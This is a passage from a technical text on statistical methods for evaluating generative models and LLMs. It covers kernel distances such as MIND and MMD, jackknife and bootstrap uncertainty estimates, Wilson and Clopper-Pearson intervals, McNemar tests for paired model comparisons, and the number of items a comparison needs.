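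MIND is biased. In the example with 0 and 2 against 1 and 3, both differences are 1, so the average is 1 even if both samples come from the same distribution. For standard Gaussian embeddings in 2,048 dimensions with 5,000 images per side, errors in the averages and spreads alone give a perfect generator an expected score of at least 3.7. But those errors grow only in proportion to $d$, because each projection has one variance to estimate, whereas the bias of FID grows with $d^2$.

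Berthet and colleagues claim that MIND with 5,000 samples can replace FID with 50,000. In their tests on 64 by 64 pixel images, MIND reliably separated generated from real images at 5,000 samples, while FID needed more than 10,000. MIND was also better than FID at ranking images by the strength of a blur and two other distortions. However, an MMD with a Gaussian kernel matched MIND on the distortions with 5,000 or more samples, and did about as well at ranking five stages of a model's training. These results support replacing FID when samples are limited, but they do not show that MIND needs fewer samples than a kernel distance. MIND's advantage over MMD is mainly that it uses less memory, because it does not need a table of all pairwise similarities.

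Chen provides an independent test, though mostly with 200 images in each sample. The table gives the power of permutation tests on CIFAR-10 embeddings that Chen reduced to 128 dimensions. ZID is Chen's own method.

| Change | FID | KID | MIND | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction by 5% | 8% | 6% | 18% | 97% |
| Added noise | 7% | 7% | 5% | 68% |
| Mean shift | 67% | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| Two of ten classes missing | 93% | 88% | 83% | 85% |

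MIND detected mean shifts and missing classes well but changes in spread poorly, much like KID. The largest samples in Chen's broader comparison had 600 images, so these results do not test the claim about 5,000 images. That claim rests on the experiments by Berthet and colleagues, which used one type of diffusion model and one image collection.

### Narrower bandwidths and combined tests

A narrower bandwidth makes the kernel respond to finer detail. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski found that setting $\sigma^2$ to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the median squared distance raised detection of rotations in music and audio from at most 4 of 20 trials to at least 18. If the bandwidth is too narrow, however, few pairs count as similar at all. At 0.01 times the median squared distance, the test detected even the mean shift in at most 4 of 20 trials.

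No single Gaussian bandwidth worked well for images. The best one detected 26 of 50 rotations on CIFAR-10. A Laplace kernel, which adds up the absolute differences between coordinates instead of squaring them, detected all 20. Reducing the embeddings to their main directions of variation largely removed this advantage, so it depends on the representation as well as the data.

The evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which kernel will work. Trying several and reporting only the one that finds a difference is invalid, because five independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 23% of the time. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski tried *MMDAgg*, an existing test that combines many kernels and bandwidths and sets stricter thresholds to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. With 780 samples, it detected at least 90% of rotations in each of the five spaces, with 13 false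 alarms in 260 trials.

MMDAgg takes longer to run than a test with a single kernel. Excluding the embedding step, one MMDAgg test on images with 780 samples per side took 10 seconds, compared with less than a second for a single-kernel test. With 10,000 samples per side, the times were nearly 24 minutes and about a minute and a half. MMDAgg also tests only whether two distributions differ, so it does not rank generators by quality.

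When a generated set contracts, its images become more similar to each other than the average pair in the pooled data, while the real images are less similar to each other than that average. Chen shows that the squared MMD adds these two deviations, which largely cancel in high dimensions. ZID also uses their difference, whose sign indicates whether the generated set has too little variety or too much. This explains the 97% for contractions in the table, but Chen selected and tuned the method, so others need to repeat the comparison with its competitors.

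Some losses of variety are hard to detect with any of the tests Radzikowski and Modrzejewski ran. They divided each collection into ten clusters and removed half of the cluster whose loss changed the overall average least. With 780 samples per side, the default Gaussian and cubic kernels, the narrow bandwidth and MMDAgg each detected the removal in at most 7 of 50 trials, and a permutation test based on the Fréchet distance detected it in at most 4 of 20.

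## Jackknife and bootstrap estimates of uncertainty

The jackknife and the bootstrap estimate the standard error of a score by recomputing it many times on altered versions of the same data. They are useful for FID, the Vendi score and many other metrics that have no standard error formula as simple as the one for a pass rate, $\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)/n}$. A permutation test shows whether two distributions differ, but it does not estimate a score's standard error.

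### The jackknife standard error

Quenouille used leave-one-out estimates to reduce bias. In 1958, Tukey proposed using their spread to estimate variance. If $\hat\theta_{(-i)}$ is the estimate without observation $i$ and $\bar\theta$ is the average of all $n$ such estimates, the jackknife variance is

$$\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\hat\theta_{(-i)}-\bar\theta\right)^2,$$

and its square root is the standard error.

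For the numbers 2, 4 and 9, the leave-one-out averages are 6.5, 5.5 and 3. The squared deviations from their mean of 5 add up to 6.5, and multiplying by 2/3 gives a variance of $13/3$, or about 4.33, which matches the textbook variance of an average. Leaving out one observation barely changes an estimate, so the leave-one-out estimates lie much closer together than estimates from fresh samples would. To correct for this, the multiplier $(n-1)/n$ is much larger than the $1/(n-1)$ of an ordinary variance.

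For any average, the jackknife gives the same standard error as the textbook formula, so it adds nothing for a plain pass rate. It is useful for smooth functions of averages, such as ratios. For an FID, an evaluator can divide the images into 20 groups, recalculate the FID with each group left out in turn, and replace $n$ with 20 in the jackknife formula. This requires 20 extra FID calculations instead of one per image.

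The jackknife fails to estimate the variance of a median, as it did the bias. With an even number of observations, every leave-one-out median is one of the two middle observations, so the estimated variance depends only on the gap between them. In large samples the estimate averages about twice the true variance, and collecting more data does not reduce its relative variability.

### Efron's bootstrap

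Ideally, an evaluator would measure uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the population. Bradley Efron's bootstrap, published in 1979, uses the sample as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw $n$ observations at random from the $n$ in the sample, with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Compute the score on this *resample*.
3. Repeat both steps $B$ times, where $B$ is often 1,000 or 2,000.
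4. Take the standard deviation of the $B$ scores as the standard error of the original score.

If a model passes 18 of 20 tests, each bootstrap draw has a 90% chance of being a pass. The resampled pass rates have a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points, the same as the binomial standard error formula gives. Increasing the number of resamples, $B$, makes this figure less noisy but adds no information about the model, because every resample is drawn from the same 20 results.

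The bootstrap estimate of the variance of an average is too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$, which makes it 5% too low with 20 observations and 33% too low with three. For the average of 2, 4 and 9, the bootstrap gives a variance of 2.89 instead of 4.33.

### Three kinds of interval

The simplest bootstrap interval is the *percentile interval*, which is the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled scores. For 18 passes in 20, it runs from 75% to 100%.

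The *studentized interval* allows for a standard error that itself changes from sample to sample. For each resample, the evaluator computes the resampled score $\hat\theta^*$, its own standard error $s^*$ and the ratio

$$t^*=\frac{\hat\theta^*-\hat\theta}{s^*}.$$

The bootstrap-t interval runs from $\hat\theta - s\,t^*_{97.5}$ to $\hat\theta - s\,t^*_{2.5}$, where $s$ is the standard error of the original score and the subscripts denote percentiles. The upper percentile sets the lower limit because, if resampled scores can be well above the original score, the original score may itself be well above the true value. For example, with an estimate of 10, a standard error of 2 and percentiles of −3 and 1.5, the interval runs from 7 to 16. If there is no formula for $s^*$, the standard error of a resampled score, the evaluator needs to estimate it with a jackknife or a second bootstrap inside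 every resample.

The *bias-corrected and accelerated* (BCa) interval uses adjusted percentiles of the resampled scores. It requires two numbers. The first, $z_0$, comes from the share of resampled scores below the original one. A share of 50% gives $z_0=0$, and a share of 60% gives 0.25, the point below which 60% of a standard Gaussian lies. The second is the acceleration $a$, which measures skewness using the leave-one-out estimates:

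$$a=\frac{\sum_i D_i^3}{6\left(\sum_i D_i^2\right)^{3/2}},\qquad D_i=\bar\theta-\hat\theta_{(-i)}.$$

Instead of the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles, the evaluator uses the levels

$$\Phi\!\left(z_0+\frac{z_0+z}{1-a(z_0+z)}\right),\qquad z=-1.96 \text{ and } 1.96,$$

where $\Phi$ converts a value into the share of a standard Gaussian below it. If both numbers are zero, the levels stay at 2.5% and 97.5%. If 60% of the resampled scores fall below the original and $a$ is zero, the levels become 7.3% and 99.3%, which moves the interval upward.

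### Bootstrap bias correction

The average of the resampled scores also provides an estimate of bias. If resampled scores are on average 3 points higher than the original score, the original is probably about 3 points above the truth. Subtracting this difference gives the corrected estimate

$$2\hat\theta-\text{average of }\hat\theta^*.$$

The plug-in variance of 2, 4 and 9 is 8.67, and the average plug-in variance over all possible bootstrap resamples is 5.78. The bootstrap-corrected estimate is therefore $2\times8.67-5.78=11.56$, while the jackknife correction gives the unbiased estimate, 13. The bias remaining after the bootstrap correction is a fraction $1/n^2$ of the true variance, which is one ninth here and would be 0.01% with 100 observations.

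### When every item passes

If a model passes all 20 items, every bootstrap resample also contains 20 passes, so the percentile interval runs from 100% to 100%. A model with a true pass rate of 95% passes all 20 items 36% of the time, since $0.95^{20}=0.36$. In those cases the interval excludes the true rate, so its coverage cannot exceed 64%.

In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) simulated this case and found 66% coverage, which matches the limit apart from simulation noise. With 10 items, coverage was 38%. When the percentile interval missed the true rate, it was usually too optimistic, lying entirely above that rate.

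The studentized and BCa bootstrap intervals also have zero width when every resample scores 100%. The studentized interval is scaled by the jackknife standard error, which is zero, and the endpoints of the BCa interval are percentiles of the resampled scores, which are all 100%.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) measured coverage over a wider range of cases. The synthetic cases used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated tests for each combination of pass rate and sample size. For the real cases, Arawjo drew small samples from large sets of benchmark results and treated the score on the full set as the true score. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals. The Wilson interval in the last column comes from a formula for pass rates and needs no resampling.

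| Items | Percentile, real | Percentile, synthetic | BCa, synthetic | Studentized, synthetic | Wilson, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 85.5% | 69.4% | 67.8% | 59.8% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 90.9% | 79.7% | 79.2% | 74.0% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 93.6% | 87.8% | 87.9% | 77.2% | 95.2% |
| 100 | 95.3% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 87.5% | 94.6% |

Zero-width intervals account for most of the coverage shortfall in the smallest samples. They occur when every item in a test passes or every item fails. Averaged over the 12 pass rates, the chance of this is 27% with 15 items, and the percentile interval missed the true pass rate 31% of the time. With 100 items, the chance is about 2%, and most of the misses have other causes.

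Seven of the 12 synthetic pass rates are at most 10% or at least 90%, where the bootstrap performs worst. The real benchmarks probably contained fewer such extremes, which would explain why the bootstrap's coverage was better on them. The synthetic results are therefore the better guide for tests that a model nearly always passes, such as many safety tests. In the worst case, the percentile interval's coverage was 17%, compared with 91% for the Wilson interval.

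### Adding an imaginary pass and failure

Anglin's repair is to add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to the data, then resample all $n+2$ results. If all 20 results are passes, the bootstrap draws from 21 passes and one failure, and the percentile interval runs from 86% to 100%. This interval had acceptable coverage throughout Anglin's simulations, which used 10 to 250 observations and true rates from 50% to 95%.

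The lower limit of 86% depends on the imaginary failure, since the data contain no failures to resample. The method works because it pulls every estimate slightly towards 50%, which offsets the optimistic bias of the ordinary bootstrap. This pull amounts to a mild assumption about the model, and it has less effect as real results accumulate.

Anglin recommends one imaginary pair over two because coverage with two pairs sometimes fell to 25% in simulations with fewer than 50 observations and high pass rates. This drop is hard to explain, since direct calculation from the described method gives about 98% coverage with two pairs for 20 items and a true pass rate of 95%. The low figure may come from a detail of the simulation, so it is weak evidence against a second pair.

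The repair is most useful for F1, the F-score that gives precision and recall equal weight. In this context, precision is the share of items flagged by a classifier that it should have flagged, and recall is the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag. In terms of counts,

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct flags, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of misses. No standard interval for a pass rate applies to this ratio. The evaluator adds one imaginary item of each kind, including one correct non-flag, and resamples the enlarged set. In an invented test with 8 correct flags, one false alarm, one miss and 90 correct non-flags, this lowers F1 from 0.89 to 0.82 before any resampling.

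Anglin tested this version on simulated data in which 10% of the items should have been flagged. The coverage of the ordinary percentile interval rarely reached 90% with 30 to 100 items and was often below 95% with 100 to 300. With the imaginary items, coverage was almost always at least 95%. At that 10% rate, a test of 30 items contains about three that the classifier should flag, so recall is estimated from far fewer items than the test contains.

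### Resampling a biased score

For a nonlinear metric such as FID, bootstrap resampling adds the sampling bias a second time. The sample differs from the generator's true distribution by some sampling error, and each resample differs from the sample by a further error of about the same size. FID is roughly a sum of squared errors, so both errors raise it on average.

In the earlier example of a perfect generator with one coordinate and 50 images, the squared difference from the reference averages 0.02 instead of zero, and resampling doubles the average to about 0.04. The same doubling occurs for two identical Gaussians in 2,048 dimensions. With 50,000 images, the plain FID is about 21 and the resampled FIDs centre on about 42. Their standard deviation is only about 0.14, so the percentile interval lies close to 42 and excludes the true value of zero and even the score of 21 that the evaluator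 would report.

The BCa interval cannot correct this, because all the resampled scores lie above the original one, so the share below it is zero and $z_0$ is minus infinity. The bootstrap bias correction does work here, since $2\times21-42=0$. Reflecting the percentile interval around $\hat\theta$ applies the same correction to an interval. If the resampled scores have 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles $q_{2.5}$ and $q_{97.5}$, the reflected interval runs from $2\hat\theta-q_{97.5}$ to $2\hat\theta-q_{2.5}$, and its centre is close to zero in this example.

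Like extrapolation, these corrections need many more images than dimensions. With 150 images, they would remove only a small part of the bias.

The Vendi score is biased in the opposite direction. Resampling 100 completely dissimilar outputs introduces exact duplicates, so the resampled scores centre on about 57 instead of 100. The resulting interval lies far below both the observed score and the generator's actual variety.

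### Duplicates in pairwise distances

Duplicates also distort the ordinary bootstrap for the squared MMD. The unbiased estimate leaves out pairs that compare an image with itself, but a resample can contain the same image twice, which brings these self-pairs back. In the earlier four-number example, the resampled estimates therefore average 0.22, the same as the biased estimate, which includes self-pairs.

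Duplicates in a bootstrap resample add an amount of order $1/n$ to the MMD estimate. If the two distributions are clearly different, the estimate varies by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the addition is negligible in large samples and the ordinary bootstrap gives a reasonable standard error. If the distributions are equal, the estimate varies only by an amount of order $1/n$, and the duplicates shift the resampled values by as much as the noise the evaluator wants to measure.

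Subtracting this shift would not be enough, because the resampled values also have the wrong shape. The problem appears even for the square of a single average. Suppose the true average is zero and the variance is 1. For large $n$, $n$ times the squared sample average behaves like $Z^2$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian, and has mean 1. The resampled version behaves like $(Z_0+Z)^2$, where $Z_0$ is the error of the original sample in standard errors. If that error is 2, the resampled values have mean 5. More data does not help, because $Z_0$ is typically about 1 in size at any $n$.

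A permutation test of whether two distributions are equal avoids both problems. Shuffling creates no new duplicates, and pooling the two samples makes the distributions equal by construction. However, the test only gives a p-value for equality and can't provide a confidence interval for the distance between two distributions that differ.

*Subsampling* can provide an interval. The evaluator draws sets of $m$ observations without replacement, with $m$ much smaller than $n$, and computes the distance for each set. These distances vary more than distances from full samples would, so the evaluator multiplies their standard deviation by $\sqrt{m/n}$ if the real and generated distributions differ, or by $m/n$ if they are equal. In an invented example, sets of 500 out of 10,000 images give a standard deviation of 0.002. The standard error for the full sample is then 0.00045 in the first case and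 0.0001 in the second. Choosing between the factors is hardest for a very good generator, whose distribution may or may not equal the real one.

### Retraining the model

Even a perfect bootstrap of one model's outputs leaves out the variation between training seeds, which matters to anyone comparing training methods.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, measured this with several hundred image generators trained on ImageNet, all of them SiT models, a family closely related to diffusion models. In the central experiment, they trained the same medium-sized design 25 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. They then generated ten sets of images from each trained network and computed the FID of each of the 250 sets.

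The FIDs ranged from 33.59 to 35.69, although every network came from the same recipe. The ten sets from a single network had FIDs with an average standard deviation of 0.137. The standard deviation of the 25 networks' average FIDs was 0.438, or 3.2 times as large. Resampling images from one network can reflect only the smaller standard deviation.

In further experiments, Dufour and colleagues varied one source of randomness in training at a time.

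| What differed between training runs | Standard deviation of average FIDs |
|---|---|
| All random numbers | 0.438 |
| Noise added to the images at each training step | 0.336 |
| Starting weights | 0.294 |
| Order of the training images | 0.221 |
| Only rounding differences between processors | 0.047 |

The contributions overlap. If they were independent, the three main sources together would give a standard deviation of 0.50, more than the 0.438 that Dufour and colleagues observed. The last row comes from 24 runs with identical random numbers. Rounding changed the weights by about 5–6% but had almost no effect on FID.

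The variation persisted with larger models and longer training. Across four model sizes and checkpoints up to 2 million training steps, the standard deviation between training runs stayed between 0.7% and 2.1% of the average FID. For the largest model, the best run needed 1 million steps to reach the FID that the worst run reached after 2 million. A researcher who trained each of two methods once could mistake this chance difference for evidence that one method trains twice as fast.

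Dufour and colleagues give several thresholds for an inconclusive gap, from 1.3% in their abstract to 3–4% in their analysis of model size. The upper end suits a comparison of two methods, each trained once. In the central experiment, a single FID from a single run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.438^2+0.137^2}=0.46$. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of 0.65, so chance alone would often produce gaps of up to about 1.3 points, or 3.7% of the average FID. Counting only the variation between image sets would lower this limit to 0.4 points.

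Part of the variation depends on how the models generate images. Many image generators have a guidance setting that controls how strongly each image must match the requested class. When Dufour and colleagues tuned this setting separately for every combination of training run and image set, the average FID fell from 34.7 to 7.4, and the relative standard deviation between runs fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Tuning also moved eight of the 25 networks by at least five places in the ranking.

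These percentages come from one family of models, one image collection and mainly one metric, so the variation may be larger or smaller for other generators. For a claim about a training method, an evaluator can treat each trained model as one observation and resample whole models. With three runs per method, as in the chest X-ray study, only ten different resamples are possible.

### Where the bootstrap remains useful

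The bootstrap performs better on graded scores than on pass/fail results because samples with no variation are rarer. Arawjo also simulated ratings from 1 to 5 and continuous scores between 0 and 1, including strongly skewed ones. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for the average score in the simulated cases.

| Items | Ratings, percentile | Ratings, studentized | Continuous, percentile | Continuous, studentized |
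|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 92.1% | 96.6% | 86.2% | 88.8% |
| 30 | 93.5% | 95.9% | 90.5% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 94.0% | 95.6% | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| 100 | 94.6% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 94.9% |

The studentized interval, the worst bootstrap method in the pass-rate table, works well for ratings. For continuous scores, however, a conventional interval computed on a transformed scale had about 95% coverage at every sample size. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. The advice is sound for averages, because simple formulas do at least as well with less computation.

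Arawjo did not test F1 or other ratios of counts, for which no such formula is readily available. For these metrics, Anglin's version with imaginary items is a reasonable choice even with fewer than 100 items. More generally, the bootstrap suits a score that changes smoothly with the data and has little bias, when the evaluator has at least a few hundred independent observations and is assessing one fixed model.

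## Confidence intervals for pass rates and for differences between models

Evaluators do not need the bootstrap for plain pass rates, because formulas from the 1920s and 1930s work better in small samples. These formulas give noticeably different intervals for the earlier example of 18 passes in 20. Evaluators can use related methods to compare two models.

### Four intervals for 18 passes in 20

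The usual textbook interval, or *Wald interval*, relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately Gaussian. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed pass rate $\hat\theta$:

$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}}.$$

For 18 passes in 20, the 95% Wald interval is 0.77 to 1.03, although no pass rate can exceed 1. With 20 items, the upper limit is above 1 whenever the model passes 17, 18 or 19. If it passes all 20, the interval has zero width.

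The Wald interval goes wrong because it uses the standard error at the observed rate. That is 6.7 percentage points here, but if the true rate were 70%, the standard error would be 10.2 points. The *Wilson interval* instead uses the standard error that each candidate rate would imply. It keeps every $\theta$ for which

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, whose two solutions are the limits:

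$$\frac{1}{1+z^2/n}\left(\hat\theta+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}\right).$$

The interval is 0.70 to 0.97. Its centre, 0.84, is about the pass rate after adding two imaginary passes and two imaginary failures to the data.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a Gaussian approximation. Its lower limit $\theta_L$ is the pass rate at which 18 or more passes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit $\theta_U$ is the rate at which 18 or fewer would:

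$$\sum_{k=18}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\theta_L^k(1-\theta_L)^{20-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{18}\binom{20}{k}\theta_U^k(1-\theta_U)^{20-k}=0.025.$$

The fourth method is Bayesian. With a uniform prior, $s$ passes and $f$ failures give a Beta$(1+s,\,1+f)$ posterior distribution for the true pass rate, and the middle 95% of that distribution is a 95% credible interval.

The table adds the exact coverage of each method for 20 items and a true pass rate of 90%.

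| Method | Interval for 18 of 20 | Coverage at a true rate of 90% | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0.77 to 1.03 | 87.6% | Coverage approaches 95% as $n$ grows |
| Wilson | 0.70 to 0.97 | 95.7% | The same, but coverage is much closer to 95% at small $n$ |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.68 to 0.99 | 98.9% | At least 95% coverage at every true rate and every $n$ |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.70 to 0.97 | 95.7% | 95% coverage on average over true rates drawn from the prior |

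Coverage jumps as the true rate changes, because a test with 20 items has only 21 possible results. At a true rate just above 99.1%, the Wilson interval's coverage falls to 84%, since it then includes the true rate only when the model passes every item. The Beta interval's coverage falls to 79% just above 98.8%. Clopper-Pearson never falls below 95%, but it is wider than necessary at most true rates. It is the safer choice when an interval that is too narrow would have serious consequences and the true rate may be close to 0 or 100%, and Wilson is a good default otherwise.

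### How much the prior matters with ten items

A Beta$(a,b)$ prior has the same weight as $a+b$ items, of which $a$ are passes. The table shows the credible interval for the pass rate after 9 passes in 10 items, under four priors.

| Prior | Weight in items | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 59% to 98% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 62% to 99% |
| Optimistic, Beta(100, 20) | 120 | 77% to 90% |
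| Pessimistic, Beta(20, 100) | 120 | 16% to 30% |

Analysts who claim no prior knowledge commonly use either the uniform or the Jeffreys prior, and the results differ by at most about 3 points here. The two strong priors give intervals that do not overlap, because each prior has twelve times the weight of the ten real results. An analyst who uses a strong prior on a small test therefore has to justify it separately, for instance with results from a very similar model.

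### Standard errors or small-sample intervals

The 92.5% coverage cited earlier for the Wald interval with 100 items comes from Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem). They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0 and 100% and, for each rate, simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). The Wald interval's coverage was well below its nominal level in the smaller tests too. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the nominal level at all four sizes, while the Clopper-Pearson interval was too wide.

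Much of the Wald interval's failure comes from zero-width intervals, as with the bootstrap. These occur when a model passes all $n$ items or fails all of them. If all true pass rates are equally likely, so is every possible number of passes, and the chance of a zero-width interval is $2/(n+1)$, which is 50% with 3 items, 18% with 10 and 2% with 100.

This simulation favours the Bayesian method because the true rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also tested fixed true rates of 50%, 80% and 95%, with 3,000 simulated tests each, and found much the same pattern. When they drew true rates from the optimistic and pessimistic distributions in the table above but kept the uniform prior for the analysis, the Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, though this problem shrank quickly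 as the number of items grew. The Wilson method's good results are stronger evidence in its favour, since it does not assume any distribution of true rates.

Their paper is partly a reply to Miller, who recommends the standard error from the central limit theorem. Miller objects to the habit of printing the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead could be chance. He proposes that developers report the number of items and put the standard error in parentheses beneath each score. Readers can then calculate a confidence interval and test the difference between two models from separate reports, even if the developers used different items. He considers the bootstrap unnecessary for averages.

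Miller also recommends adjusting the standard error when items come in related groups, reducing the noise in a model's answers, comparing models item by item, and calculating in advance how many items a comparison needs. One way to reduce the noise is to record the probability the model assigns to the correct answer instead of sampling an answer. This works for multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately, but not when it reasons at length first.

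Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Suppose a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between one third and one across questions, so its expected score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its more probable answer, which is correct for three quarters of the questions. Its expected score becomes 75%, so lowering the temperature has changed the quantity being estimated.

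The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Bowyer and colleagues assume that evaluations need error bars and accept the central limit theorem for tests with thousands of items. Miller claims that relying on it is valid only for a large number of questions. For 900 passes in 1,000, the Wald interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9% and the Wilson interval from 88.0% to 91.7%, so the choice hardly matters. Bowyer and colleagues don't name a sample size at which the Wald interval becomes safe, because it depends on the case, and they recommend the more robust methods throughout. This is good advice for the interval itself, since Wilson takes one line of code. The standard error is still worth reporting for readers who want to combine results.

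### Overlapping intervals

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their error bars overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A passes 480 of 600 items and model B passes 510 of 600 different items. The Wald intervals run from 76.8% to 83.2% for A and from 82.1% to 87.9% for B, so they overlap. But the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2}=\sqrt{1.63^2+1.46^2}=2.19\text{ points}.$$

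The 5-point difference is 2.28 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.02. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 9.3 points and excludes zero.

If both models have the same standard error $s$, a difference is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds $1.96\sqrt2\,s$, or $2.77s$. Two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds $3.92s$, so a difference between $2.77s$ and $3.92s$ is significant even though the intervals overlap. When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.006, as Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*.

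Error bars that show one standard error cause the opposite mistake, because they stop overlapping at a difference of only $2s$, where the p-value is 0.16. Arawjo found that when AI companies' charts had error bars at all, the bars nearly always showed standard errors, often without a label. The reliable method is to calculate an interval for the difference itself.

### Comparing models on the same items

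Models usually answer the same test items, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Pairing the answers removes this shared difficulty from the comparison. For each item, the evaluator subtracts model A's score from model B's, then treats the differences as a single sample. The variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B)}{n},$$

where $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the item scores. If the scores are positively correlated, the covariance term makes this smaller than the unpaired variance. Miller calls the reduction "free" because it requires no extra data.

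His fictional example shows how paired intervals can change a conclusion. The model Dreadnought beats Galleon on two of three tests, by 3.1 points in coding and 2.7 points in multilingual mathematics. Galleon wins the third, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, by 2.5 points. Only the interval for Galleon's win excludes zero once the analysis pairs the two models' scores and accounts for the multilingual test repeating each question in several languages.

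With pass/fail scores, only the items on which the models disagree help show which is better. Let $b$ be the number of items that only A passes and $c$ the number that only B passes. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss. *McNemar's test* calculates how often $b+c$ tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. The exact version is conservative because few splits are possible. The *mid-p* version counts the probability of the observed split at half weight, which lowers the p-value.

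The *Bonett-Price interval* estimates the size of the difference. It adds one imaginary item that only A passes and one that only B passes. With $\tilde d=(c-b)/(n+2)$ and $\tilde s=(b+c+2)/(n+2)$, the interval is

$$\tilde d\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\tilde s-\tilde d^{\,2}}{n+2}}.$$

In both invented cases below, A passes 80 of 100 items and B passes 85.

| | Many disagreements | Few disagreements |
|---|---|---|
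| Only B passes | 10 | 5 |
| Only A passes | 5 | 0 |
| McNemar, exact p-value | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| McNemar, mid-p value | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bonett-Price interval, in points | −3.0 to 12.8 | −0.1 to 9.9 |

An unpaired test gives a p-value of 0.35 in both cases, because it uses only the totals. Pairing makes the evidence much stronger when the models rarely disagree. In the right-hand column, the mid-p value is below 0.05 but the interval barely includes zero. The two methods use different approximations, so they can give different results in borderline cases.

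Arawjo compared methods for paired data with 15 to 100 items, using simulated results and samples from real benchmarks. Among tests for pass/fail data, he recommends McNemar's mid-p. On the simulated data, it gave false positives in 1.9% of cases and detected real differences in 33%, compared with 1.0% and 28% for the exact version. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test was slightly more powerful, but its result disagreed with the Bonett-Price interval about three times as often.

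Arawjo prefers the Bonett-Price interval to a Bayesian paired method from Bowyer and colleagues. On simulated data, Bonett-Price had average coverage of 97.9% and a lowest coverage in any scenario of 91.7%, compared with 97.4% and 89.0% for the Bayesian method. The gap in lowest coverage is weak evidence because each scenario had only 300 repetitions, which gives a coverage near 90% a standard error of about 1.7 points, and the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low. A better argument for Bonett-Price is that, according to Arawjo, the Bayesian method deteriorates above about 125 items. This is probably because the method draws 10,000 candidate values from the prior, and fewer of them fit the data as the number of items grows.

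The Bayesian approach directly gives the probability that one model is better than another. For models tested on different items, Bowyer and colleagues draw many values from each model's Beta distribution and count how often one exceeds the other. If A passes 18 of 20 and B passes 16 of 20, the probability that A has the higher true rate is 80%, assuming independent uniform priors.

### How many items a comparison needs

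A test with too few items will probably miss a real difference. To detect a difference $\delta$ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the required number of items is approximately

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{V}{\delta^2},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the difference for one item. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and the 80% power.

Suppose models A and B have true pass rates of 80% and 85%. If they answer different items, then $V=0.8\times0.2+0.85\times0.15=0.2875$, and the comparison needs about 900 items per model. If they answer the same items and disagree on 15% of them, B alone passes 10% and A alone passes 5%. Then $V=0.15-0.05^2=0.1475$, and the comparison needs about 460 items, all answered by both models.

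| Share of items on which the models disagree | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 150 |
| 10% | 310 |
| 15% | 460 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 29% | 900 |

The models must disagree on at least 5% of items because their pass rates differ by 5 points. If they disagree on 29%, the rate expected if their results were unrelated, pairing doesn't help. An evaluator can estimate the disagreement rate from earlier tests of similar models.

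In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference requires 969 questions, so he concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000. Many specialised tests are far smaller. With 100 shared items and 15% disagreement, the chance of detecting a 5-point difference is only about one in four. A significant result from such a test would also exaggerate the difference. If the models disagree on exactly 15 items, model B must win at least 12 of them for a mid-p value below 0.05, which means an observed lead of at least 9 points.

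Sampling more answers per question can partly make up for having too few questions. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question from each model instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Many models on one small test

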